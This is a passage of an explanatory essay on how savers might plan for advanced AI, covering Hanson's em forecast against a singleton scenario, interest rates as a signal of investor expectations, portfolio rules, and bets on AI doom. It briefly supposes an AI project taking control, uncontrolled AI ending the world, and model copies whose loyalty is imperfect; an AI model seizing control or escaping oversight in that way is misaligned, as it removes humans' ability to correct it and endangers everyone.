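Wages have not collapsed. Economists still disagree about how much of the weak hiring of young people in jobs such as programming is due to AI. The American labour share fell up to 2019, but that was before companies had today's models, so it isn't evidence for Hanson's forecast. His theory predicts that pay in an occupation will start to fall along with the price of computing once a machine can do the whole job for less. No large occupation has clearly reached that point.

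In a keynote talk, *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nothing a company achieves in its laboratory will put everyone out of work overnight, even if AI begins to improve itself. He describes people in Silicon Valley who are trying to get rich before their skills lose their value and they join a "permanent underclass". He would rather they built skills that complement AI. If he is right, the next decade may look like neither scenario, and the ability to work will remain most people's largest asset.

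80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) treats the difference between clean and messy work as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting. A programming task with an automatic test is clean, while running a shop, with its staff, suppliers and government paperwork, is messy. Researchers have put AI managers in charge of a real café and shop to see how they perform. Success at clean tasks can speed up AI research years before machines replace most workers. That order would be bad for savers, because the race could end before shareholders had gained much from cheap labour.

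Whole-brain emulation is much further off. In 2024, scientists published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, some 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram shows which cells connect, but not everything about how each one responds. Shulman cited a 2008 roadmap's estimate that human emulations would be feasible by the middle of the century. AI could bring that date forward, but it would then probably have taken over much human work before the first emulation existed.

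The machines now entering the economy are therefore not ems. Hanson's advice to savers also covers them, but some of his reasons for optimism fit them less well. An em begins with a human's memories, habits and friendships, and in his story it owns things and owes money. Today's AI models have learned from human writing but have not lived a human life, and they own nothing. A few companies control millions of copies of each model. In this respect, these copies resemble Shulman's loyal groups more than Hanson's crowd of indebted lawyers, although their loyalty is far from perfect.

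### What the signs can tell a saver

| Observation | Scenario it favours |
|---|---|
| Several companies have public models of similar ability | Many powers |
| Rivals copy new methods within months | Many powers |
| Anyone can download models that are some months behind | Many powers |
| Companies keep their strongest models to themselves | One power |
| AI speeds up AI research | One power if the gains stay in-house, otherwise both |
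| Machines take jobs and the labour share falls | Both |
| Shares in AI companies rise | Both |

Savers are most likely to notice the signs in the last two rows, but those signs don't indicate who will end up in control. A project on its way to becoming a singleton would also replace workers and excite investors until shortly before it took control.

Even the close race is only moderate evidence that many powers will last, because a race can be close until the final months. Suppose a saver first thinks the two scenarios equally likely, and gives a race as close as this one in 2026 a 90 per cent chance if many powers will last and a 60 per cent chance if one power will eventually win. Seeing the close race then raises the saver's probability of many powers from 50 to 60 per cent. Stronger evidence, such as a leader that stopped selling its best models while its rivals fell further behind,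 would be needed to change the estimate greatly.

Economic growth could eventually provide a better test. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* covers Yudkowsky's disagreement with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano expects world output to double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. The four-year doubling would require growth of about 19 per cent a year, against roughly 3 per cent now, and would give savers and lagging projects years of warning. Yudkowsky thinks growth could look ordinary until very shortly before an AI takes over, so the lack of a boom so far doesn't rule out a singleton.

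## What bond prices say about investors' expectations

Growth statistics only describe the past, so people who want an earlier warning have tried to infer investors' expectations from prices. Yudkowsky made an early attempt in the 2007 blog post whose comments contain the opposite pieces of advice to savers. He had just seen another poll about when the singularity would happen and considered it worthless. He thought a prediction market might do slightly better, but nobody can collect on a bet that pays out only if the market no longer exists.

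His solution was for one side to pay in advance. Suppose Ann expects gold to become worthless in 2020, and Ben expects this in 2030. Ben pays Ann one ounce of gold a year from 2010 to 2020. If gold still has value after that, Ann pays Ben two ounces a year from 2020 to 2030. Ann keeps the ten ounces if she is right, and Ben gets back twice what he paid if he is right. Yudkowsky wrote that if a market in such bets settled on a date around 2080, he would take as much of the free money as he dared.

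Hanson replied in the comments that these bets would only reveal interest rates. One ounce paid in 2010 for two ounces in 2020 is a loan at about 7.2 per cent a year. If Ben could safely earn 3 per cent elsewhere, he breaks even on this loan if there is a 33 per cent chance that, by 2020, gold will be worthless or Ann won't repay him. But a very impatient lender who was sure of repayment might demand the same rate. Interest rates reflect both people's impatience and their beliefs about the future, and Hanson thought the two were very hard to separate. Yudkowsky added a note to his post that Hanson had shown why the idea wouldn't work.

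### Two reasons to save less

In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if interest rates partly reflect beliefs about the future, existing rates can help show whether investors expect advanced AI. People who expect to be either very rich or dead in ten years have little reason to save now. If many people save less, borrowers compete for a smaller pool of savings, and the real interest rate rises.

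To cover both cases, the earlier formula for the interest rate needs h, the yearly chance that money stops mattering:

r = ρ + h + σg

Chow and colleagues set σ at 1 and ρ, people's impatience, at 1 per cent. With no extinction risk, growth of 2 per cent then implies a real interest rate of 3 per cent, and growth of 30 per cent implies 31 per cent. But growth of 2 per cent with a 28 per cent yearly chance of extinction also implies 31 per cent. A saver who saw such a rate could tell that investors expected an enormous change, but not whether they expected Hanson's boom or a singleton that made money useless.

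A small chance of drastic change barely moves bond yields, and it is just as hard to tell from them which change investors expect. Suppose investors see some chance that AI changes everything in exactly 20 years. In one case growth jumps from 2 to 30 per cent, and in the other money becomes useless. Consider a bond that pays 1 unit, adjusted for inflation, in 30 years. If growth were sure to stay at 2 per cent, investors would pay 0.407 for it today. If they were sure of the boom, they would pay only 0.025, because they would be much richer by then. With a 10 per cent chance of the boom, the price is 0.9 × 0.407 + 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.368, which gives the buyer 3.33 per cent a year.

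| Chance that AI changes everything in 20 years | 30-year real rate if it brings 30 per cent growth | 30-year real rate if it makes money useless |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3.00% | 3.00% |
| 10% | 3.33% | 3.35% |
| 25% | 3.89% | 3.96% |
| 50% | 5.11% | 5.31% |
| 90% | 9.22% | 10.68% |

The two columns are almost the same until investors are nearly certain. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin says that growth of 30 per cent would certainly raise interest rates a lot, but that growth of 5 per cent would be hard to detect in them.

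Chow and colleagues found almost no research on interest rates and extinction, so they rely on studies of how life expectancy affects individuals' saving and education. In Malawi, people saved more and spent more on education after a new AIDS therapy lengthened their lives. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which cuts life expectancy to around 60, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less in a future they don't expect to see, though most investors have only a vague worry about AI rather than a diagnosis.

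The historical evidence is more direct for growth. In the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, growth has tended to be faster in the ten years after ten-year real interest rates were higher. But rates and growth have both drifted down over recent decades, so the many observations may reflect little more than one shared trend. Good investment opportunities could also have raised both rates and growth, without anybody saving less.

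Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that an economy can grow in two ways, by making more of what people already buy or by inventing things that nobody can buy yet. Someone who expects a treatment for ageing to go on sale in 2045 may want to save for it, however rich they expect to be.

### From below zero to above 3 per cent

Interest rates were low when Chow and colleagues first made their argument. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real rate of −2.4 per cent, so its buyers accepted a loss after inflation. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at about 1.6 per cent. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors gave little weight to transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, or they were badly wrong and anyone who knew better could profit by betting that rates would rise. They estimated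 the potential gain in American government bonds alone at $1 trillion or more.

Real rates have since risen a great deal. According to FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 30-Year Constant Maturity*, the American 30-year real rate averaged −0.44 per cent in November 2021, 1.40 per cent in December 2022 and 2.73 per cent in May 2026. It reached 3.19 per cent on 23 November 2026, according to the German market report *US-Anleihen* (2026). FRED's *Market Yield on U.S. Treasury Securities at 10-Year Constant Maturity* shows that the ten-year real rate averaged 2.18 per cent in June and 2.78 per cent in October. It stood at 2.91 per cent on 2 December, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026). These rates are among the highest in two decades, but the ten-year rate was higher in January 2000, at 4.41 per cent.

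With the settings Chow and colleagues use, a 30-year rate of 3.19 per cent is roughly what one would expect in an economy that grows at 2 per cent and never develops advanced AI. In March 2026, when the rate was 2.75 per cent, Halperin similarly thought it was nothing like what one would see if investors shared San Francisco's expectations about AI. But the same formula gives 3 per cent for November 2021, when the actual rate was more than three percentage points lower. In the table, a 25 per cent chance of transformation adds less than one point, so the formula's ordinary errors could easily hide it. The level of rates is therefore good evidence that investors are not close to certain of an imminent transformation, but weak evidence about whether they give it a smaller chance.

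Investors and analysts disagree about why rates have risen. Robertson (2026), in *AI-driven surge in bond yields could be next risk for markets*, reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and similar companies had issued almost $220 billion of bonds by mid-August, compared with $108 billion in all of 2025. Governments were also borrowing heavily, and investors expected central banks to raise rates. If rates rose because AI companies borrowed more, the rise shows that these companies want to build data centres, not that households have stopped saving because they expect to become rich or to die.

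The bank ING attributes about a fifth of the recent rise in long-term yields to AI, according to Financial Express' *AI boom blamed for 20% of US bond yield surge*. It estimates that about 70 per cent of AI's effect comes from hopes of higher productivity and growth, and about 25 per cent from companies' borrowing. On those estimates, hopes of AI-driven growth would explain about 0.14 percentage points of a one-point rise in yields.

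Brooks (2026), in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, doubts that the AI boom has been keeping long-term yields high and blames government debt instead. When investors sold AI shares in early November over fears of stricter rules for data centres, long-term yields hardly moved, although they should have fallen if the boom had been keeping them high. But one week is a short test, and investors may have thought the new rules would hurt AI companies' profits without changing how much the companies needed to borrow.

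Chow and colleagues have also revised their paper, and Andrews and Farboodi describe the June 2026 version in the latest revision of *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, first circulated in 2025. Chow and colleagues now also stress that AI could make people less certain about their future income and so lead them to save more, which lowers interest rates. The appendix discusses other models in which faster growth leaves rates flat or lowers them, including some where growth brings new kinds of goods. So interest rates could be low even if investors expect AI to change a great deal.

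### Who would correct the price

One critic on the forum where the argument first appeared thinks interest rates could stay low even if well-informed investors were sure that transformative AI was near. An asset that pays $100 the day after the AI arrives would be worth nothing to its last owner if money is useless by then, because everyone is dead or has all they want. Nobody would then buy the asset the day before, or the day before that, unless they hoped to sell it to somebody more foolish. Investors who expected this would sensibly spend more, but a few of them can't spend enough to move rates in a world with about $500 trillion of assets. The critic estimated that tens of millions of people would have to change how much they save before rates moved, so rates would roughly reflect the expectations of well-off savers in America and Europe.

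The argument is right about an asset that pays only after money has lost its use, but interest rates can rise years earlier. A bond that pays everything in 30 years loses about a quarter of its price when its yield rises by one percentage point. An investor could borrow such bonds, sell them, buy them back after the fall and spend the profit long before any AI arrived. Somebody who did this with inflation-linked bonds in December 2022 would have done well, because by November 2026 they had lost roughly a third of their real value. The profit would have depended only on rates rising, so it would have been just as large if government deficits were the whole cause.

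The critic's argument applies much better to a singleton than to Hanson's economy. Someone who expects a singleton to make money useless can't enjoy winnings that arrive too late, whereas a late payoff still attracts investors who expect Hanson's economy, because they want as much wealth as possible when wages collapse. The critic accepted that investors behave differently if they think savings may still matter. One commenter said they knew many investors who expected transformative AI soon and were betting on it by buying AI shares, and that these investors were also keener on cheap 30-year mortgages. A low interest rate is weaker evidence against a coming singleton than against Hanson's economy, because people who expect a singleton have little reason to make the trades that would raise the rate.

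### What happened when new models came out

The level of interest rates has too many causes for anybody to isolate the effect of AI, so Andrews and Farboodi look at how yields change when news about AI arrives. They use 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They track yields on American government bonds from 30 trading days before each release to 30 trading days after it.

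Long-term yields fell on average around the release of a new AI model, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks afterwards. The fall usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had tried the models early. The simple argument about saving predicts instead that yields would rise if each new model made investors think that riches or extinction were closer.

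Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain the result by drawing 5,000 sets of random dates, with as many dates in each year as there were real releases. They then corrected for having tested many bonds. Chance would produce a result this extreme about 4 per cent of the time for the 15 trading days on either side of a release, and 13 per cent of the time for 30 days on either side. The evidence is therefore stronger for the immediate fall than for its persistence.

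Yields fell mainly around the releases that were good news about AI progress, as measured by forecasts on the website Metaculus. People there forecast when a single AI system will first pass a demanding set of tests of general intelligence. The median forecast moved closer to the present around 17 of the releases and further away around the other 13. For the 17, chance would produce a result this extreme less than 1 per cent of the time over the shorter period and 4 per cent of the time over the longer one. There was no statistically significant change in yields around the other 13.

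The sample has only 30 releases, and 16 of them came in 2025, so the periods around them overlap. GPT-4 and the first Claude also came out four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed, which itself moved bond prices. The fall in yields remains statistically significant when Andrews and Farboodi leave out any single date, but not when they leave out certain pairs or trios. At long maturities, the fall also remains when they draw the random dates from other events that move markets, such as Federal Reserve meetings and inflation reports.

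These falls took place while interest rates were rising overall. The 30-year real rate rose from 1.60 to 2.58 per cent between November 2022 and December 2025. Thirty permanent falls of 0.1 percentage points would have lowered it by three points. So either much of the effect fades after six weeks, or other forces pushed rates up very strongly.

### Competing explanations

Marginal Revolution's *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (September 2025) summed up an earlier version of the study, which covered releases in 2023 and 2024, as "No". That version found that yields fell, which in the simplest model means that investors expect slower growth or see less chance of an extreme outcome. The 2026 version finds a similar fall over a longer period, but Andrews and Farboodi now conclude that investors do take transformative AI seriously, because news about AI moves the prices of bonds that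 have no direct connection with it.

In the simple model with σ = 2, the average release corresponds to a drop of 0.049 percentage points in expected yearly consumption growth, or to a drop of 0.098 points in the yearly chance of an extreme outcome (either extinction or such abundance that nobody needs money). The second number is twice the first because the model multiplies growth by σ when calculating the interest rate.

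The implied changes are hard to believe when added up over 30 releases. Expected growth would have fallen by 1.47 points, which is most of rich countries' normal growth. If the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell instead, it would have fallen by 2.93 points, so it must have been at least 2.93 per cent when ChatGPT appeared. That amounts to a chance of nearly 60 per cent over 30 years. Few investors can have believed that in November 2022, when the 30-year real rate was only 1.6 per cent.

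Another test is whether extreme outcomes alone can explain the price changes. An ordinary government bond and an inflation-linked one that mature on the same day are equally useless if, by then, humanity is extinct or everybody has all they want, so a change in the chance of either outcome should affect both prices by the same percentage. Around the releases, ordinary long-term bonds gained slightly more than inflation-linked ones, so changing fears of extinction or hopes of abundance can't fully explain the price changes. The difference was only marginally significant, and it may mean that investors expected lower inflation.

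A different explanation is that some people own far more shares than others. In Maresca's 2026 model, AI speeds up growth but moves wealth towards people who hold risky assets. Those who rely on wages and safe bonds may expect to consume less even though the economy grows faster. They want to save more, so they accept a lower safe interest rate. Chen's premium on AI shares comes from the same fear of becoming poorer.

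This explanation fits a Hanson-style transition best. Suppose a worker expects to consume a fifth less in ten years, while a shareholder expects to consume three times as much. With σ = 2 and impatience of 2 per cent, the worker would lend at any rate above about −2.5 per cent, and the shareholder would borrow at any rate up to about 24 per cent. If shareholders could borrow freely against their future gains, they would compete for the worker's savings and push the rate up. If they can't, perhaps because lenders don't trust such uncertain gains, the rate could stay close to the lowest the worker will accept.

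Chow and colleagues expect the owners to have more influence on asset prices because they are richer. They also doubt that the economy could grow by 30 per cent a year without benefiting everyone. In Hanson's model, however, wages collapse while output grows rapidly. The first point is still a serious problem for anyone who takes falling yields as a sign that Hanson's transition is near.

Models of such a transition can also give the opposite result. Maresca (2025), in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*, assumes that households will control automated labour in proportion to the wealth they have when AI arrives. Owning capital then brings a large later reward on top of its normal return, so a loan has to pay far more interest to compete. In the main scenarios, one-year interest rates rise to 10 to 16 per cent before the AI exists. Hanson's supporters could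 therefore cite either a rise or a fall in rates as evidence, depending on which model they preferred.

Two other explanations don't require workers to become poorer. Ricardo Caballero suggests that AI's gains go mostly to rich households, which save a larger share of what they have and so have more to lend. Howard Kung and colleagues suggest that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its debt safer. But Andrews and Farboodi find that the price of insurance against an American default barely changed around the releases, which counts against this second explanation. The fund manager PIMCO nevertheless says in *Does AI Raise or Lower Neutral Rates* that better public finances and extra precautionary saving could both hold real rates down for some years.

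Share prices might have helped to settle the matter, since Maresca's 2026 model and Caballero's both depend on shareholders gaining. Andrews and Farboodi find no clear response in the S&P 500 or in Nvidia's shares. This is some evidence against both models but doesn't refute them, because faster growth can raise or lower share prices. Bond yields also don't show who bought the bonds, or whether the buyers feared for their wages.

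None of these explanations fully explains why yields did not rise after disappointing releases. The 13 supposedly disappointing releases may still have been good news, but less good than the other 17. On another Metaculus question, about whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, the forecast probability rose by an average of 0.5 percentage points around those 13 releases and 1.3 points around the others.

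Daniel Björkegren, building on the same study, finds that yields fall around releases of closed models, which only their maker can run, but rise around releases of open-weight models. This would happen if investors expected closed models to enrich a few owners and open ones to spread the gains, but also if they thought open models made a catastrophe more likely.

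## How much to save and what to hold when the scenario is unknown

Market prices don't reveal which scenario is coming. The 2007 commenter favored shares for people with no idea what to expect, and called the reasoning "Pascalian", after Blaise Pascal's argument that betting on God's existence risks little and could win everything. If a singleton gives everyone a pension, money put into shares is wasted, but the saver loses at most what it could have bought earlier. If Hanson is right and owners keep their property, the gains could be enormous. If neither happens, a young person who held only shares has still saved sensibly for retirement or a bequest.

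The commenter called shares the "quasi-dominant" option. One option strictly dominates another if it turns out better in every case, so someone who has such an option can ignore probabilities. Holding shares doesn't strictly dominate spending everything, because a person who spent everything does better under the singleton. Doing better in two cases out of three is also a weak reason to hold shares if the third case is much more likely than the other two.

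The gain in satisfaction is also proportionally smaller than the gain in money. Under logarithmic utility, a hundredfold rise in spending adds only about 6.6 times as much satisfaction as halving it takes away. Halving spending now for a chance of that rise later is therefore worthwhile only if the chance is at least 15 per cent.

The Straits Times' *AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement* similarly goes through the scenarios and concludes that people will need savings whether AI turns out like the railways, transforms everything (a cure for cancer would mean more years of retirement to pay for), or disappoints. Only extinction would make saving pointless, and it argues that this possibility shouldn't dictate anyone's plans. That is reasonable for readers who already think extinction is unlikely, but listing the scenarios doesn't show that they are right. In the disappointing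 scenario, the stock market falls and takes years to recover, so people would need savings but would wish they had held something other than shares.

One reader objected that the 2007 commenter's three possibilities left out a breakdown of society without any singularity, in which shares held through a broker or another institution might vanish. The commenter replied that this was a case of no singularity in which investments lose their value. That is true, but a person with worthless shares would need nothing under a generous singleton and might go hungry after a breakdown. Both possibilities are reasons to buy fewer shares, and the risk of a breakdown is also a reason to store food.

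### Dividing 100 between now and later

A small example shows how much the probabilities matter. A person with logarithmic utility and no impatience has 100 to divide between spending now and saving for later. With probability s, money is worthless later. With probability e, machines have taken over paid work, so the person's wage is zero but their savings have grown tenfold. With probability n, nothing unusual has happened, and the person earns 100 and has doubled their savings. If they save x, their expected satisfaction is

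ln(100 − x) + e ln(10x) + n ln(100 + 2x)

plus whatever they enjoy when money is worthless, which doesn't depend on x. At the best x, saving one more unit costs as much satisfaction now as it can be expected to bring later:

1/(100 − x) = e/x + n/(50 + x)

The person should save 25 if the ordinary future is certain and 50 if Hanson's is. If all three futures are equally likely, the best amount is 31.6. If money has a 60 per cent chance of becoming worthless and the other two futures have 20 per cent each, it is 20.5. Saving nothing is right only if Hanson's future has no chance and money has at least a 50 per cent chance of becoming worthless. In a post on X quoted in IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk, Worth $868.5b, Claims Saving Money Is 'Pointless' in AI Future* (2026), Musk again called saving for the distant future pointless, as if savings were certain to become useless.

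There is a simple rule for whether uncertainty should raise or lower saving. Suppose the person saves 25, as they would in ordinary times. One more unit saved then brings three times as much satisfaction in Hanson's future as in the ordinary one (10/250 against 2/150). Putting x = 25 into the equation shows that the person should save more than 25 if 3e + n is greater than 1. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, this means

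e > s/2

So someone who thinks Hanson's future is more than half as likely as worthless money should save more than usual, and otherwise less.

The tenfold growth of savings affects none of these answers. Since ln(10x) equals ln 10 + ln x, the growth adds ln 10 to the utility of the savings, however much the person saves. They would save the same amount if savings grew a hundredfold, or not at all, just as the return made no difference in the earlier formula for spending. The same holds if savers will control automated labour in proportion to their wealth, as Maresca assumes, because twice the savings would bring twice the income.

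With logarithmic utility, people should save for Hanson's future because they would lose their wages. If wages vanished and savings only doubled, as in the ordinary future, the person would still save 50. The boom would affect how much someone who kept their job should save. With a later wage of 100, they would save 45 if savings grew tenfold, instead of 25 if savings doubled, because tenfold growth would make that wage worth only 10 in today's money. This example supports Hanson's original advice to insure against falling wages more than it supports the 2007 commenter's hope of profiting from a bull market.

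The commenter did add the condition that property rights survive, and the best amount to save depends heavily on it. If the three futures are equally likely, but there is a 50 per cent chance in Hanson's future that humans lose everything they own, the best amount to save drops from 31.6 to 21, which is less than in ordinary times.

### How risk aversion changes the answer

The growth of savings cancels out only when σ is 1. The table shows the best amount to save out of 100 for three values of σ.

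| Beliefs about the future | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary future certain | 50 | 25 | 12.1 |
| Hanson's future certain | 90.9 | 50 | 24.0 |
| All three equally likely | 66.5 | 31.6 | 17.4 |
| Money worthless 60%, the others 20% each | 40.3 | 20.5 | 13.5 |

If σ is 2, the boom reduces saving. A person sure to lose their wage would save 41 if savings doubled, but 24 is enough if savings grow tenfold. If σ is 0.5, the boom raises the same person's saving from 67 to 91, because the higher return makes it worth spending less now.

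In the last row, the person with σ = 2 saves slightly more than in ordinary times, despite a 60 per cent chance that the savings will be useless. They are so afraid of having neither wages nor savings that a 20 per cent chance of Hanson's future outweighs the likely waste. For them, extra saving is justified if Hanson's future is at least about a quarter as likely as worthless money.

### Six experts and their pensions

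Some people who think AI might well kill everyone have had to decide how much to save. Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?* summarises Business Insider's interviews with six AI safety experts, who aren't representative of AI researchers in general. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts the probability of extinction within ten years above 50 per cent. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* quotes him saying he hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade.

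In the three-future example, a person who sees a 50 per cent chance that money becomes worthless and a 50 per cent chance of the ordinary future should save nothing. But if the other 50 per cent goes to Hanson's future, they should save 33, which is more than in ordinary times. The same is true for the years after retirement, when people have no wage in any future. So Soares's choice fits the example only if he expects to keep earning whenever humanity survives. If the chance of worthless money is 10 per cent, roughly the risk that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton estimates for the same decade, a person who otherwise expects an ordinary future should save 21 instead of 25.

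Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, puts the risk of extinction over the next century at 99.9 per cent unless humanity changes course. He still saves as much as he can, according to Dagens PS's *AI-experten sparar inte till pensionen*, because he would rather not be poor if the 0.1 per cent chance of survival comes true. This argument is weak on its own, since with logarithmic utility, a 0.1 per cent chance of needing the money and having no wage justifies saving only about 0.1 out of 100. A better reason is that his forecast covers a whole century. If the danger is the same every year, humanity has about a 25 per cent chance of surviving the next 20 years, which would justify saving about 20 out of 100.

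Adam Gleave, who runs the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe or extinction over several decades. He saves more than before, because he thinks AI could make it hard for him to earn a living. Given his view of extinction, the rule also recommends saving more, provided he sees a chance above about 7.5 per cent that he will lose his wages but savings will keep their value.

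Two others who see a similar risk of extinction or catastrophe differ on whether to plan for old age. David Krueger, who thinks the chance of extinction is more than 50 per cent, spends no time planning for retirement. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz puts the chance of catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime at about 70 per cent and still plans for old age, partly for his family's peace of mind.

### The same portfolio, but less of it

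A person who expects money to become worthless should probably invest less overall, but they need not change how they divide their investments between shares and other assets.

A retired person with logarithmic utility has 100 to spend or invest. Shares will quadruple in a boom and halve without one, while bonds keep their value. If a boom is as likely as no boom, the best plan is to save 50 and put five-sixths of it in shares. If there is instead a 60 per cent chance that money becomes worthless, and a 20 per cent chance each of a boom and no boom, the person should save only 28.6 but still put five-sixths of it in shares. The split stays the same because bonds and shares would be equally useless if money lost its value. If a boom became only a third as likely as no boom, the best fraction in shares would drop to a quarter.

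Merton (1969), in *Lifetime Portfolio Selection under Uncertainty*, derived the standard rule for what to hold. An investor with constant risk aversion σ, who can choose between a safe asset and shares, should put this fraction of their wealth in shares:

(μ − r)/(σv²)

Here μ is the expected return on shares, r is the safe return and v is the volatility of shares (the standard deviation of their yearly return). The formula doesn't include impatience. If shares are expected to return 6 per cent with a volatility of 20 per cent, safe assets return 2 per cent and σ is 2, the investor should hold half of their wealth in shares.

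Merton (1971), in *Optimum Consumption and Portfolio Rules in a Continuous-Time Model*, showed that a constant chance of dying acts like extra impatience. The yearly chance that money stops mattering had the same effect in the earlier formula. Either chance would make the investor in the example spend more of their wealth each year but still hold half of it in shares.

*Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025), a repost from the blog Model Thinking, applies this result to a choice between bonds, AI shares and other shares. It concludes that assigning a high probability to doom is not a reason to hold fewer shares. If both kinds of shares beat bonds on average and tend to move in opposite directions, an investor should always hold some non-AI shares.

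The result fails if the event destroys one asset and spares another. Merton considers a "safe" asset that might suddenly become worthless. If the chance of this is 1 per cent a year and the promised return stays at 2 per cent, the investor in the example should raise their holding of shares from 50 to about 73 per cent. A government that depended on taxing wages might default in this way when machines took the jobs. But a government that seized AI companies and still honoured its own bonds would give investors a reason to hold fewer shares.

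The result also doesn't hold for someone who earns wages. *Portfolio Choice with CRRA Utility (Merton-Samuelson)*, a set of lecture notes, points out that the investor in this model has no wage and faces no risk except from their investments. The 30-year-old in the earlier example has 40,000 in shares and future wages worth about 1.07 million. If those wages were as safe as bonds, the 50 per cent rule would call for about 555,000 in shares, far more than the person has. This is a common argument for young people to hold only shares. But if machines might take the job, the wages are much riskier than bonds, and the person needs investments that do well if the job is lost that way. *Hedging the Singularity* treats AI shares as partial insurance of this kind.

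Gleave's investments follow similar reasoning. Dagens PS reports that he owns shares in the AI computing companies CoreWeave and Nebius and the memory-chip makers Micron and SK Hynix, and keeps about half of his money in broad global funds. If AI disappoints, he expects to lose money on the AI shares but to have many years of earning wages in which to recover. The same portfolio would be much riskier for somebody close to retirement, who would not have those years.

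### Borrowing against the end of the world

A person who is nearly certain that money will soon be useless should go further and borrow. Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky made a bet in January 2017 that works like such a loan. Caplan paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI that nobody controls has not ended the world by 1 January 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still on the Earth's surface on that date.

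Money that doubles in 13 years returns about 5.5 per cent a year, and Caplan regarded the bet mainly as a prediction that real interest rates would stay below that. In the comments, the economist Scott Sumner asked how the bet differed from any other loan, and someone else pointed out that Caplan also had to consider whether Yudkowsky would pay. These are good objections to treating the $200 as a measure of anyone's beliefs, and Hanson had made a similar one to Yudkowsky's gold bets.

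Yudkowsky wrote that the bet didn't necessarily represent a strong belief. He had lost two bets of several thousand dollars in 2016, on a Go match and on the American presidential election, while Caplan kept winning. He joked that he wanted to use Caplan's luck to save the world.

Suppose someone discounts the future at 2 per cent a year and expects to spend the same amount in 2030 as in 2017. They gain from taking $100 in 2017 and owing $200 in 2030 if they think the world has more than a 35 per cent chance of ending in between.

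*Another End-of-the-World Bet* (Caplan 2026) reports a second bet with the same deadline. Caplan paid Greg Colbourn $250 in return for $500 after inflation, a rate of at least 19 per cent a year. On the same assumptions, a borrower would need to put the chance of doom before 2030 at about 46 per cent or more. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a similar bet in which Colbourn was paid 10,000 euros, with a deadline at the end of 2027. Colbourn had said that AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90 per cent chance of bringing doom. The other bettor put the yearly risk of extinction at one in ten million and wanted the winnings for animal charities.

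Caplan says he has never met a believer in AI doom who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their last years, and that they obviously would if they took their view seriously. The three-future example partly supports him, but it also shows that a person can take doom very seriously and have a good reason not to borrow. If money has an 80 per cent chance of becoming worthless and the ordinary future has a 20 per cent chance, the person should borrow 25 and later repay 50 out of a wage of 100. But if one percentage point shifts from worthless money to Hanson's future, the person should save 1.6, because otherwise they might owe money with no wage to repay it. Logarithmic utility makes this effect extreme by treating zero spending as infinitely bad, and welfare payments or bankruptcy law would weaken it.

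One forum writer suggested that such people instead bet on governments adopting protective policies, such as an American moratorium on data centres. They would win money if the policy passed, when they would expect to live long enough to use it, and lose money if it failed, when they would expect to have little time to spend it. Critics replied that a very successful policy could lead to such abundance that the winnings would hardly matter, and that a $100 bet on a moratorium gives somebody else a $100 incentive to block it.

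### Should believers in doom bet against shares?

An investor can profit from falling prices by selling short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and buying them back later. Buying a put option, which gives the right to sell at a fixed price, is less risky. A put is cheap if that price is far below today's, because it pays only in a crash.

The economist Tyler Cowen thinks people who worry about AI should buy such puts. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he suggests they spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on them and keep their other investments. He expects that in most disasters there would be great alarm well before everyone died, and the owner could cash in the puts then. He suspects that people who won't buy them don't really believe their own warnings.

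Cowen was answering the journalist Tom Chivers, who thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously but sees a real risk that it kills everyone. Chivers thinks betting against shares would be a terrible idea in the first case and pointless in the second. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, agrees that people who worry about AI have good reason to buy shares. Most of the investment advice he has heard from them was optimistic, such as to buy Nvidia. He argues that, in financial terms, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble.

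Merton's formula supports Chivers's view on short selling. Under the formula, an investor shorts shares only if their expected return is below the safe return. In the earlier example, the retired person would short shares only if a boom were less than a sixth as likely as no boom, whatever the chance that money becomes worthless. Someone can therefore be very worried about extinction and still expect shares to do well for as long as money matters.

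Chivers is less convincing on puts, because an enormous boom need not raise share prices. If σ is 2, news of much faster growth could cut them by two-thirds, and puts would then pay even though AI was going well. Puts can also be worth buying when a crash is unlikely. Suppose a put pays 20 times its cost in a crash that halves the owner's other wealth. Under logarithmic utility, each unit of money is then worth twice as much to them, so the put is worth buying if the yearly chance of such a crash is above about 2.5 per cent. If half of these crashes came too late for anyone to spend the winnings, the threshold would be about 5 per cent.

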